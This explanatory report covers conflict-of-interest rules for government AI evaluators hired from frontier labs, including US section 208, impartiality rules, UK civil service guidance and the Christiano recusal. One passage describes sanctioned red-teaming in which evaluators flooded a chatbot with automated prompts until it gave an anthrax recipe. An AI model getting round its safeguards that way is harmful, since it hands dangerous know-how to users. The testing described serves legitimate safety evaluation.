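# Conflict-of-Interest Rules for Government AI Evaluators Recruited from Frontier AI Labs

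## What conflicts arise when AI lab employees become government evaluators?

A conflict of interest is a private interest or tie that could influence, or reasonably appear to influence, how an official does a public task. Such conflicts are common among government evaluators, who test AI models for a public body or direct or advise on such tests. The work requires close knowledge of how advanced models behave, and many people who have that knowledge gained it at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A researcher who moves from a lab to a public testing body may still own shares in the lab, have friends there, or expect to return. Ethics rules handle some of these ties fairly well but barely address others.

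### Who tests the models, and with what legal force

In the United States, the government's AI evaluator is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." Most of its work so far carries the older abbreviation, CAISI.

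CAISI is a small body with unsettled leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. One director lost the post within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after about three months. The acting head, Arvind Raman, is also the director of NIST and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

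CAISI cannot force a company to submit a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

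Still, a CAISI finding may have more influence than its advisory status suggests. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Mitchell does not report that the tests led the department to lift the controls. But the department ran both the tests and the controls, so an evaluator's judgement could plausibly affect whether a company may sell a model abroad.

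The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff have evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister broke that department up, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists AISI among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. (AISI's website was still naming the old department at the end of November.)

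AISI's new director is Henry de Zoete, a startup founder and long-time government adviser on technology. Its chief strategy officer is Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as AISI's directors. The chair is the tech investor Ian Hogarth.

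*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

Unlike CAISI and AISI, the European Union's evaluators have compulsory powers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, works under the EU AI Act of 2024. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from the company behind a model. If these are insufficient, or if the model may pose a systemic risk across the Union, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to the source code. It may appoint independent experts to do this, so conflicts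 of interest can arise among outsiders as well as staff. Under Article 93, it can call on the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became the AI Office's first head in 2024.

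### From access agreement to report

Government evaluators in Britain and America get access to models through agreements with the labs, which often cover unreleased models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI announced such agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It is less clear how much evaluators learn about how the models are made. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train their top models.

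Next, someone has to decide which dangers to look for and how to measure them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test named DualChem. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, assembled 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. People with doctoral-level training reviewed the questions. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions away from the models because a model that has already seen a test can score well without having the skill.

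In other tests, evaluators try to get past a model's safeguards. The Star describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. To test hacking ability, AISI staff had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

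The evaluators then report their findings to the company, whose engineers try to fix the problems and report back. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits this kind of exchange, run jointly by CAISI and AISI, with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings also help companies decide how to release a model, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

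Government evaluators publish their findings last, if at all. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, but it keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In the United States, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In November, CAISI released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could already do. The guidance covers methods and does not report what CAISI's staff have found in particular models.

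People make judgement calls at each of these stages, and outsiders can seldom repeat the work because they have neither the unreleased model nor the hidden questions. So readers of a report have to trust the people who wrote it more than they would in most sciences.

### Where the evaluators come from

AISI is open about its links to the industry and uses them to recruit. In June 2026 its website listed Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, as a former head of OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hogarth, the chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic. The interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, so the lab experience was concentrated in the technical posts, where people interpret test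 results. AISI does not publish the share of its staff who come from labs, but it says on its home page that it has over 100 technical staff, "including senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) later announced that Leung would give up her full-time technology post at the end of September, become vice-chair, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

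Lab experience has been rarer among CAISI's leaders. Collin Burns, who was director for only days in April 2026, had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI. But his successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a research nonprofit, and Raman is an academic.

Former lab employees tend to arrive with shares because equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, is usually a large part of a researcher's pay. Employees earn it over several years through a process called vesting. Google DeepMind's staff receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can sell it on any trading day once it vests. Employees of unlisted labs can generally sell only when the company arranges or permits it, so someone may leave with a large holding and no ready buyer. The sums can be very large. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May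 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. If it did, a stake worth $10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth more than $2 million, before accounting for dilution from new share issues.

### Four kinds of conflict

The easiest conflict to see is a financial stake that an evaluator still holds in a lab. Suppose she owns shares in the company whose model she is testing. If she reports that its safeguards fail, the release may slip and her shares may lose value. If she is testing a competitor's model, a harsh report may benefit her, so keeping her away from the models of the company whose shares she owns does not fully resolve the conflict. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after joining AISI, a choice he called "expensive".

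Loyalty and grievance can create conflicts of interest even when no money is involved. A former lab researcher testing safeguards that his old teammates designed might accept a teammate's innocent explanation for an ambiguous transcript sooner than he would accept it from a stranger. A colleague who left the same lab after a quarrel over safety might read the same transcript as proof that she had been right. Their employment records show that they worked at the lab, but not whether that biases them or in which direction. Their lab experience is also why they were hired, since people who have built safeguards are likely to know where to look for weaknesses.

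An evaluator who has never worked at a lab may still hope to work at one. The Star reports that AISI staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. An evaluator deciding whether to call a safeguard failure "serious" or "limited" may well consider that a future employer will read the report. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, left shortly after the January 2025 change of administration and later joined Anthropic. Goldman's account does not suggest that she favoured the company while in office. In general, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the prospect of a lab job has influenced an evaluator's judgment.

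The fourth kind of conflict concerns secrets, and it can arise when an evaluator enters or leaves government. A recruit may know exactly how a former employer's filters catch dangerous requests, and usually has a contractual duty to keep that confidential. Using the knowledge would let him attack the model more effectively but might break his contract, while withholding it would give the public a weaker test than he could have run. On the job he also learns new secrets, such as rivals' unreleased models and their weak points, or test questions like DualChem's. A lab that later hired him could train a model on those questions, and the model's score would then mean very little.

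Ethics officers also classify conflicts as actual, potential or apparent. An evaluator who owns shares in a lab and is testing its model has an actual conflict. If she owns the same shares but is building office software, the conflict is potential, and it becomes actual when her manager moves her to the testing team. An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect although the interest does not exist. For example, newspapers may assume she is rich from her shares when she left the lab before any of them vested. These labels do not describe the evaluator's behavior, so someone with an actual conflict may still report honestly. An apparent conflict can still discredit a report if readers cannot check it.

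### What the remedies can reach

Governments rely on five main remedies for conflicts of interest. Disclosure means telling the employer, and sometimes the public, about an interest. Recusal means taking no part in a matter because of a conflict. Divestment means selling or otherwise giving up a financial interest to remove a conflict. A waiver is formal permission to work on a matter despite a conflict. A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving public service or a company during which certain work or contacts are prohibited.

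| | Money held in a lab | Loyalty or grievance | Hope of a future job | Inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals the holding | Reveals the old job, not the feeling | Reveals offers and talks, not hopes | Reveals where someone worked, not what they know |
| Recusal | Covers that lab's models; rivals' models need separate thought | Works if the feeling concerns one lab | Works once talks with a particular lab begin | Prevents use in one test |
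| Divestment | Removes the conflict, if the owner can sell | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cooling-off period | No effect on shares the person keeps | On entry, gives feelings time to fade | On exit, delays the reward | On exit, lets secrets go stale |

A waiver can apply to any declared conflict. The official who grants it decides that the government's need for the person's work outweighs the risk from the conflict. That may often be the right decision, because so few people can test frontier models, but the evaluator still has the shares or the friendship that created the conflict.

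Recusal does more harm to evaluations when the team is small. If the only person who understands a lab's safeguards has to sit out every test of that lab's models, her colleagues will do the work less skillfully, and a fault missed through inexperience is as bad for the public as one missed through bias. Recusal also assumes a tie to one company. An evaluator who would gladly work for any of the leading labs has no particular lab to avoid, and no event triggers a recusal rule until a recruiter calls.

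Confidential knowledge needs different protection from shareholdings, because a person who sells their shares in a lab still remembers how its filters work. Recusal limits where that knowledge can be used, and a cooling-off period makes it less current by the time the person starts the new job. The duty to keep it confidential has to come from employment contracts, trade-secret law and official secrecy rules, and a breach can be hard to prove when the person took only what they remembered.

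## When does US law bar an evaluator from working on a model?

Two sets of federal rules can bar an evaluator from working on a model. A criminal statute bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and impartiality rules, which carry no criminal penalty, cover former employers and close relationships. Congress and the ethics regulators wrote these rules long before anyone tested AI models for the government. No court appears to have applied them to a model evaluation, so several answers below are inferences from the general rules.

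### The criminal statute

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which the employee knowingly has a financial interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. Prosecutors do not have to show that the employee was biased or made any money. They rarely bring such cases. TRAC Reports, which compiles federal enforcement data, had counted two under section 208 in fiscal year 2026 by August. In practice the statute works mainly through agency ethics officers, who tell staff which matters to stay out of. An employee who follows an ethics officer's advice in good faith cannot be disciplined for doing so but can still be prosecuted, though prosecutors may take the advice into account.

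The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the conduct rules for the executive branch, defines the statute's terms in part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations. People participate "personally" if they do the work directly or actively supervise the person who does it. Their participation is "substantial" if it matters to the outcome, even if someone else makes the final decision. The statute lists advice, recommendation and investigation alongside decision and approval, so the director's signature on a report doesn't exempt an evaluator who worked on it. A researcher who designs attacks on a model's safeguards participates, as does the manager who directs her. A colleague who keeps the servers running probably doesn't, because the regulation excludes administrative and peripheral work. But a single act can be enough if it comes at a critical step, such as approving the report's conclusion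 that a safeguard failed.

A "particular matter" is one that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a discrete and identifiable class of them. Testing a named company's unreleased model under a signed agreement clearly fits that definition. The term also covers some industry-wide work. In the ethics office's examples, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, but a change in how the tax authorities calculate depreciation for everyone is not. CAISI's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user is harder to classify. Anyone may use the guidance, which makes it look broad, but only a few companies make models that need such a test, so a cautious ethics officer could reasonably treat it as a particular matter affecting a small class.

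The statute reaches well beyond the employee's own money. It attributes to the employee the financial interests of:

- a spouse or minor child
- a general partner in a business
- an organisation that the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- any person or organisation with whom the employee is negotiating about a future job, or already has an arrangement for one.

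So if an evaluator's husband holds shares in a lab, she has a conflict under section 208 even if she has never worked in the industry. An evaluator on leave from a lab with a promise of his old job back also has one, because the promise is an arrangement for future employment. The list leaves out parents, adult children, siblings, unmarried partners and friends. The impartiality rules cover some of those people. (Separate regulations on job-seeking start earlier than actual negotiations.)

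The last element is the most difficult to apply to AI testing. Under the regulation, a financial interest disqualifies an employee only if the matter will have a "direct and predictable effect" on it. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes later. It is not direct if it depends on events that are speculative or independent of the matter. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will occur, regardless of the amount of money involved.

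The Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as also affecting its parent company. Owning Alphabet shares can therefore disqualify an evaluator from testing a Google DeepMind model, even though one model's test result may have little effect on Alphabet's total value.

### Does a voluntary evaluation affect a lab's finances?

An evaluator who owns shares in the company whose model she tests could argue that the test has no direct effect on their value, because CAISI's tests are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a sale. She tells the company what she found, and any loss would follow from what the company decides to do about it. If CAISI keeps the report private, investors and customers would not learn of it either.

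This argument is weaker than it looks, because the company's decision depends on the test. The exchange is meant to let the company's engineers fix what the evaluators find, and those fixes take staff time and can delay a launch. The expense may be small for a company of that size, but the regulation disregards the size of the effect. A good result also has a financial effect if the company uses it to reassure customers. The argument works better for, say, a research exercise on a model that has been on sale for a year, where no decision is pending and nobody outside CAISI will see the scores.

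Events in 2026 strengthened the case for treating pre-release tests as covered, though it is unclear by how much. The main example is the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models, since CAISI tested the company's safeguards around the same time. An evaluator's work is very close to a financial effect if she knows that the department is deciding whether a company may sell a model abroad and that her findings will go to the people deciding. Losing an export market is a large and foreseeable loss. The evaluator would be close to that effect even if she had no vote, because advice counts as participation.

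The White House's testing framework is harder to assess without a published text. Its relevance to section 208 depends on whether a release has to wait for the test. If it does, even by custom, an evaluation starts to resemble a new drug review, where a reviewer's shares in the manufacturer would clearly be a problem. If companies give the government early access but still launch as planned, the framework matters much less. Calling the testing voluntary does not settle the question, since a company may feel unable to refuse a department that has already restricted a competitor's exports.

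Section 208 most likely covers a pre-release test of a lab's leading model when the evaluator holds shares in that lab. It's less likely to cover routine measurements that don't inform any decision. Ethics officers will probably advise recusal in both situations, because an evaluator who takes part when the law forbids it risks prosecution, while recusal loses the agency only one person's time on one test.

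### Small holdings in listed companies

The statute allows the ethics office to exempt interests that are too remote or too small to affect someone's integrity. Until 1989, agencies could write such exemptions for their own staff. Congress then gave that power to the ethics office alone, as the Office of Government Ethics (1996) explained when it issued the current exemptions. The office's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the main limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created an exemption for funds that concentrate on one industry. Those limits still apply, and the office's *Public Participation Opportunities*, which lists its current rulemaking, showed no proposal to change them at the end of August 2026.

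| What the employee holds | What the employee may work on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a company that is a party to the matter | A test of that company's model | $15,000 across all the parties |
| Listed shares in a company that is affected but is not a party | A test of a competitor's model | $25,000 across all affected companies |
| Listed shares in companies that belong to an affected class | Guidance or rules for the whole class | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |
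| A mutual fund concentrating on the affected industry | Any of these | $50,000 across all such funds |

The limits apply to the combined holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children. Diversified mutual funds have no limit, so an evaluator whose retirement savings are in a broad index fund can test Google's models even though the fund owns Alphabet shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* notes that an employee whose holdings in industry funds exceed the $50,000 limit can still ask for an individual waiver.

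The share exemptions cover only "publicly traded" securities, so they don't help an evaluator who holds shares in a private lab. For company shares, "publicly traded" means registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. An evaluator with $14,000 of Alphabet stock may test a Google model without breaking section 208, but a colleague with $500 of stock in an unlisted lab may not test that lab's model, assuming the test has a direct and predictable effect on that financial interest.

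That looks backwards if the aim is to prevent the bigger temptation. A plausible reason is that a listed share has a public price and its owner can sell it the same day, while a private share's value depends on the last funding round and may multiply at the next one. If a lab lists its shares, its former employees can use the exemptions, but few will benefit at first because an engineer with several years of equity is likely to hold far more than $15,000.

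### Waivers and disclosure forms

An employee whose holdings exceed the limits can ask for a waiver. The employee must fully describe the matter and the financial interest to the official responsible for the appointment, and get a written decision before starting work. For an ordinary employee, that official must find that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's service. The official may consider the value of the holding compared with the rest of the employee's wealth, the sensitivity of the matter, the employee's role in it, and how much the agency needs the employee. But need alone does not meet the test. If the only person at CAISI who understands a certain lab's safeguards owns little besides that lab's shares, the official would find it difficult to sign the finding honestly.

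Congress set an easier test for temporary experts on federal advisory committees. The official who appoints them may certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A part-time adviser on CAISI's staff who isn't on such a committee must meet the stricter test.

Agencies must release a waiver to anyone who requests it, though they can withhold information that freedom-of-information law protects. They do not have to publish waivers otherwise, so a reader of a CAISI report will not learn from the report whether someone worked on it under a waiver and would have to ask.

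Ethics officers learn about holdings mainly from two forms. Senior officials file the OGE Form 278e, which is public. It lists assets in broad value bands, and filers must also report most purchases and sales of shares above $1,000 within 45 days. More junior staff whose work could create a conflict file the OGE Form 450, which the agency keeps confidential. That form lists assets without their values, so an ethics officer who sees a private lab on it still has to ask what the shares are worth. Most technical evaluators below the senior ranks would probably file the confidential form, if the agency requires them to file at all.

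Anyone who files the public form more than 30 days late owes $200, an amount the Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for Ethics in Government Act Violations* (2025) left unchanged. The same rule raised the maximum civil penalty for knowingly falsifying the form, or wilfully failing to file it, to $75,540.

The Trump administration has created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career officials in posts that influence policy. The Office of Government Ethics' rule *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (July 2026) keeps each post's existing financial disclosure requirements when an agency moves it into the category. An evaluator who filed a confidential disclosure form before such a move would still file a confidential one afterward.

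### Former employers and payments for leaving

A new recruit may be barred from testing her old lab's models even if she has sold all her shares. Under 5 CFR 2635.502, part of the executive branch's conduct standards, she has a "covered relationship" with anyone she has worked for in the past year as an employee, officer, consultant or contractor. If her old employer is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should not take part unless her agency authorises it. The year runs from the day she left the lab, so if she takes six months off before joining CAISI, six months remain when she starts.

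The rule also covers members of the employee's household, relatives with whom the employee has a close relationship, and the employers of a spouse, parent or dependent child, including some people section 208 leaves out. For example, an evaluator would normally need authorisation to test a model made by the lab where their father works. Under the rule, employees should also raise ties outside these categories, such as a close friendship with someone on the safety team or a feud with a former manager, if they think those ties could cast doubt on their impartiality. That depends on the evaluator noticing the problem and being willing to talk about it.

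An authorisation is easier to get than a section 208 waiver. A designated official weighs the government's interest in having the evaluator do the work against the risk that people will doubt the result, and may consider how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. At a small institute, that difficulty will often favour authorisation. But an authorisation cannot resolve a conflict under section 208, so an evaluator who still owns shares needs a waiver for them.

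Under one of the conduct standards, 5 CFR 2635.503, an employee who received an "extraordinary payment" from a former employer before joining the government must stay out of matters in which that employer is a party. The restriction lasts two years from the date of payment. The payment, which can include stock as well as cash, must be worth more than $10,000. The employer must also have decided on it after learning that the person was being considered for a government job, and made it outside its established compensation or benefits programme. The rule probably applies if a lab hears that an engineer is going to CAISI and lets her keep $300,000 of shares that had not vested, but probably not if the lab has a written policy that lets every departing employee with three years' service keep such shares.

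Section 209 of title 18, a criminal provision like section 208, bars anyone except the government from paying or topping up a federal employee's salary for government work. A lab cannot make up the difference between a researcher's old pay and her CAISI salary, and both the lab and the researcher commit an offence if it does. The section allows her to stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan.

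In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that section 209 does not apply to payments made before the recipient becomes a government employee. Boeing had given five executives who were leaving for government jobs a total of $485,000 to soften the drop in their pay. A lab can therefore give an engineer a large parting payment the week before she starts at CAISI without breaking section 209. Under the two-year rule, she may keep the money and work for CAISI, but she has to stay off the lab's matters until the two years are over. The rule does not stop her from testing the lab's competitors.

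No presidential ethics pledge currently appears to add to these rules. President Biden's January 2021 pledge barred political appointees from matters involving their former employers for two years, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pledge would have made little difference to most evaluators because it did not cover career technical staff.

### Part-time advisers and borrowed staff

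Agencies can bring in outside experts as "special government employees", who work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to them in full, but section 209 does not, so a company may keep paying its employee's normal salary while he advises the government part-time. Section 208 closes most of this gap for evaluators. Because the company is still his employer, its financial interests count as his, and he may not work on a test that affects them without a waiver. The one-year impartiality rule also applies.

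The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits, usually for up to two years at a time. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so a lab could not send an engineer to CAISI this way. Section 208 applies to borrowed staff as it does to regular staff. Because they still work for the lending organisation, its financial interests count as theirs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets people on leave from universities work on general rules that affect their university along with many others. This exemption would not cover a contract between the agency and that university.

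The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes such a loan, in which Benjamin Buchanan came from Georgetown University to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month. His research centre at Georgetown had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that borrowed AI staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

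Buchanan made policy and did not test models, but an evaluator on loan could have the same chain of ties. Section 208 would probably not cover those ties, because it counts the interests of the employer, here a university, but not the investments of a donor to a foundation that supports one of the university's centres. An ethics officer could still consider the connection under the impartiality rule. The funding alone does not show that anyone changed their views, because, as the Examiner itself points out, donors often choose people who already agree with them.

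### An engineer who still holds shares

Suppose an engineer left a privately held lab eight months ago and now works at CAISI. Her vested shares in the lab, valued at about $400,000 in its last funding round, make up most of her savings. Her manager asks her to test the lab's next model before its release.

Section 208 very likely bars her because she would be doing the test herself, it concerns one company's product, and the result could change when or how the lab sells that product. The small-holding exemptions do not apply because the shares are private. The law allows a waiver, but the official would have to find that $400,000 is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the work of someone who owns little else. The impartiality rule also blocks her because she left the lab less than a year ago.

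The one-year period ends four months later, but she still can't test the model because she owns the shares and section 208 has no time limit. If she had sold them on her first day, perhaps with the tax deferral the government offers to employees who must sell, she could test the model after those four months, or sooner with an authorisation. She would have to wait longer if she had received a special leaving payment.

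Her manager then asks her to test a competitor's model instead. The impartiality rule's one-year clause no longer applies, since she never worked for the competitor. Section 208 might still apply, because the ethics office recognises that a matter can affect a company that is not a party to it. In one of its examples, an adviser reviewing a new cancer drug holds $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only similar drug. Approval would cut that company's sales, so the adviser has a financial interest and may take part only because the shares are listed and worth less than $25,000.

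The engineer's shares are private, so she could not use that exemption. It is uncertain whether testing a competitor's model affects her old lab as directly as one drug affects the sales of its only substitute. It probably does if the two labs compete for the same large customers and a bad result could delay the competitor's launch by two months, and probably does not if the competitor makes a small specialised model. There is no settled threshold between these cases. Most of the frontier labs sell similar general-purpose models, so an ethics officer might well keep her off all of their pre-release tests until she sells her shares. Until then, she could test hardly any frontier models, although CAISI would have hired her for her knowledge of them.

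The result would be different if she had come from Google DeepMind with $12,000 of Alphabet stock, because Alphabet is a listed company. Under section 208, the $15,000 exemption would allow her to test Google's models, and the $25,000 exemption would allow her to test competitors' models. She would still have to wait the remaining four months before testing a Google model, unless CAISI authorised her to start earlier.

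### Paul Christiano and the OpenAI Foundation

In the best-known recent case, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board on 9 September 2026, and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and holds a large stake in it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. The announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI, and a footnote said he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

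The part about OpenAI follows almost directly from the statute. Christiano is a director of the Foundation, so section 208 treats its financial interests as his, whether or not he owns any shares. Its stake in OpenAI is plainly such an interest. The small-holding exemptions do not apply, because they cover shares held by an employee's family, not by an organisation the employee serves.

The Foundation did not explain why he would also stay out of evaluations of other companies' models. The reasoning about competitors is a likely explanation, because a finding that delays a rival's launch could raise the value of OpenAI and of the Foundation's stake in it. Evaluators also often compare companies' models, which makes it difficult to test a Google or Anthropic model without forming a view on OpenAI's. They see unreleased models and their weak points, and competitors would have good reason to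 object if a member of OpenAI's safety committee had that access. A blanket recusal also avoids deciding case by case how directly each test affects OpenAI. These reasons are inferred, but they fit both the law and the wording of the footnote.

How far the recusal extends to CAISI's other work is less clear. Guidance on how to evaluate models is not a model evaluation, but it could affect OpenAI as one of a handful of developers. If the guidance is a particular matter, section 208 would probably require him to stay out of it, and "all OpenAI-related matters" would have to be broad enough to include it. An adviser who takes no part in evaluations or in guidance for frontier developers can advise on little of CAISI's core work. The announcement also did not give the recusal's start date, which matters because talks about a future board seat can trigger the rules before the appointment does.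 In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining, chiefly the danger of losing control of advanced AI, but did not mention the CAISI role or the recusal.

Accounts of Christiano's appointment differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, while the Foundation described his role at the company as that of a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, supports the Foundation's version. It found that his appointment met a condition, agreed with California's attorney general, that the Foundation add a director who does not sit on the company's board. Either way, the result under section 208 is the same, because the Foundation directorship is enough to create the conflict.

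Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) described a narrower recusal, limited to government work related to OpenAI, but the Foundation's own wording is the better guide to its scope. The newspaper also reported that Christiano left Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the government in 2024. In 2026 he instead took on an outside role and relied on recusal, which leaves the conflict in place and restricts what he can do for CAISI.

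It is unclear whether Christiano still advises CAISI. His website listed the position in July 2026, and the Foundation described it as current in September, but Axios used the past tense in reporting the same appointment. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI but was still a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department, which probably means he had given up the leadership post and kept the advisory one. In the November podcast *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and a new OpenAI board member, and described his government work as past. Constantin's (2026) report on that interview, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, did not mention a CAISI role. Neither Patel nor Constantin reported that he had resigned. If he has left, the rules for former officials apply to him instead of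 section 208.

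## What does the UK require of AI Security Institute staff and leaders?

The British civil service rules have no equivalent of section 208. An AISI researcher who tests her old lab's model while holding shares in the lab may face disciplinary action, but owning the shares does not make her work a crime. The British rules also contain few definitions and no financial thresholds. People must declare their interests, and managers then decide how to handle them.

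Two sets of rules apply at the AI Security Institute. Its researchers and managers are civil servants, who follow the Civil Service Code, the Civil Service Management Code and government guidance on outside interests. The chair and outside advisers are appointees, who follow a code for board members of public bodies. The government has published detailed agreements with two of these appointees but very little about the employees, who do the testing.

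### Rules for employees

The UK government's (2016) Management Code sets the basic rule on shares. (The web page for the UK government's *Civil Service management code* (2013) shows an update in January 2026 but no later edition.) Civil servants may invest freely unless the nature of their work calls for limits. They must not take part in any decision that could affect the value of their investments. If they could use their position to benefit shares held by themselves, a partner or their children, they must declare those shares. The department can then tell them to keep the shares, sell them or manage them in a certain way.

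"Could affect" is an easier test to meet than the "direct and predictable effect" in US law. The code has no exemption for small holdings, so a literal reading would bar someone with £500 of Alphabet stock from any decision about a Google model. However, an evaluation may not count as a decision, because AISI cannot block a release. This question does not arise under Section 208, which also covers advice and investigation.

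The UK government's newer guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, updated in November 2024, closes most of the gap. It says a conflict exists if an interest could impair someone's judgement, whether or not that person makes the final decision. It covers every grade and people on fixed-term contracts. Successful candidates must declare relevant interests before the department makes an offer, and again when they change roles or acquire a new interest. These interests include shares, outside work, previous jobs and close relationships. The guidance extends to parents, siblings, adult children and close friends, most of whom section 208 leaves out.

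The employee's line manager usually decides how to handle an interest. They first judge whether it is relevant, then classify any conflict as actual, potential or perceived. An actual conflict has to end, so the employee may, for example, change duties, recuse themselves, sell the shares or give up an outside role. An employee with a potential or perceived conflict may carry on under safeguards such as closer monitoring. The guidance advises managers to consider how they would explain the decision to a judge and to have a colleague check it. Disputes can go up to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant.

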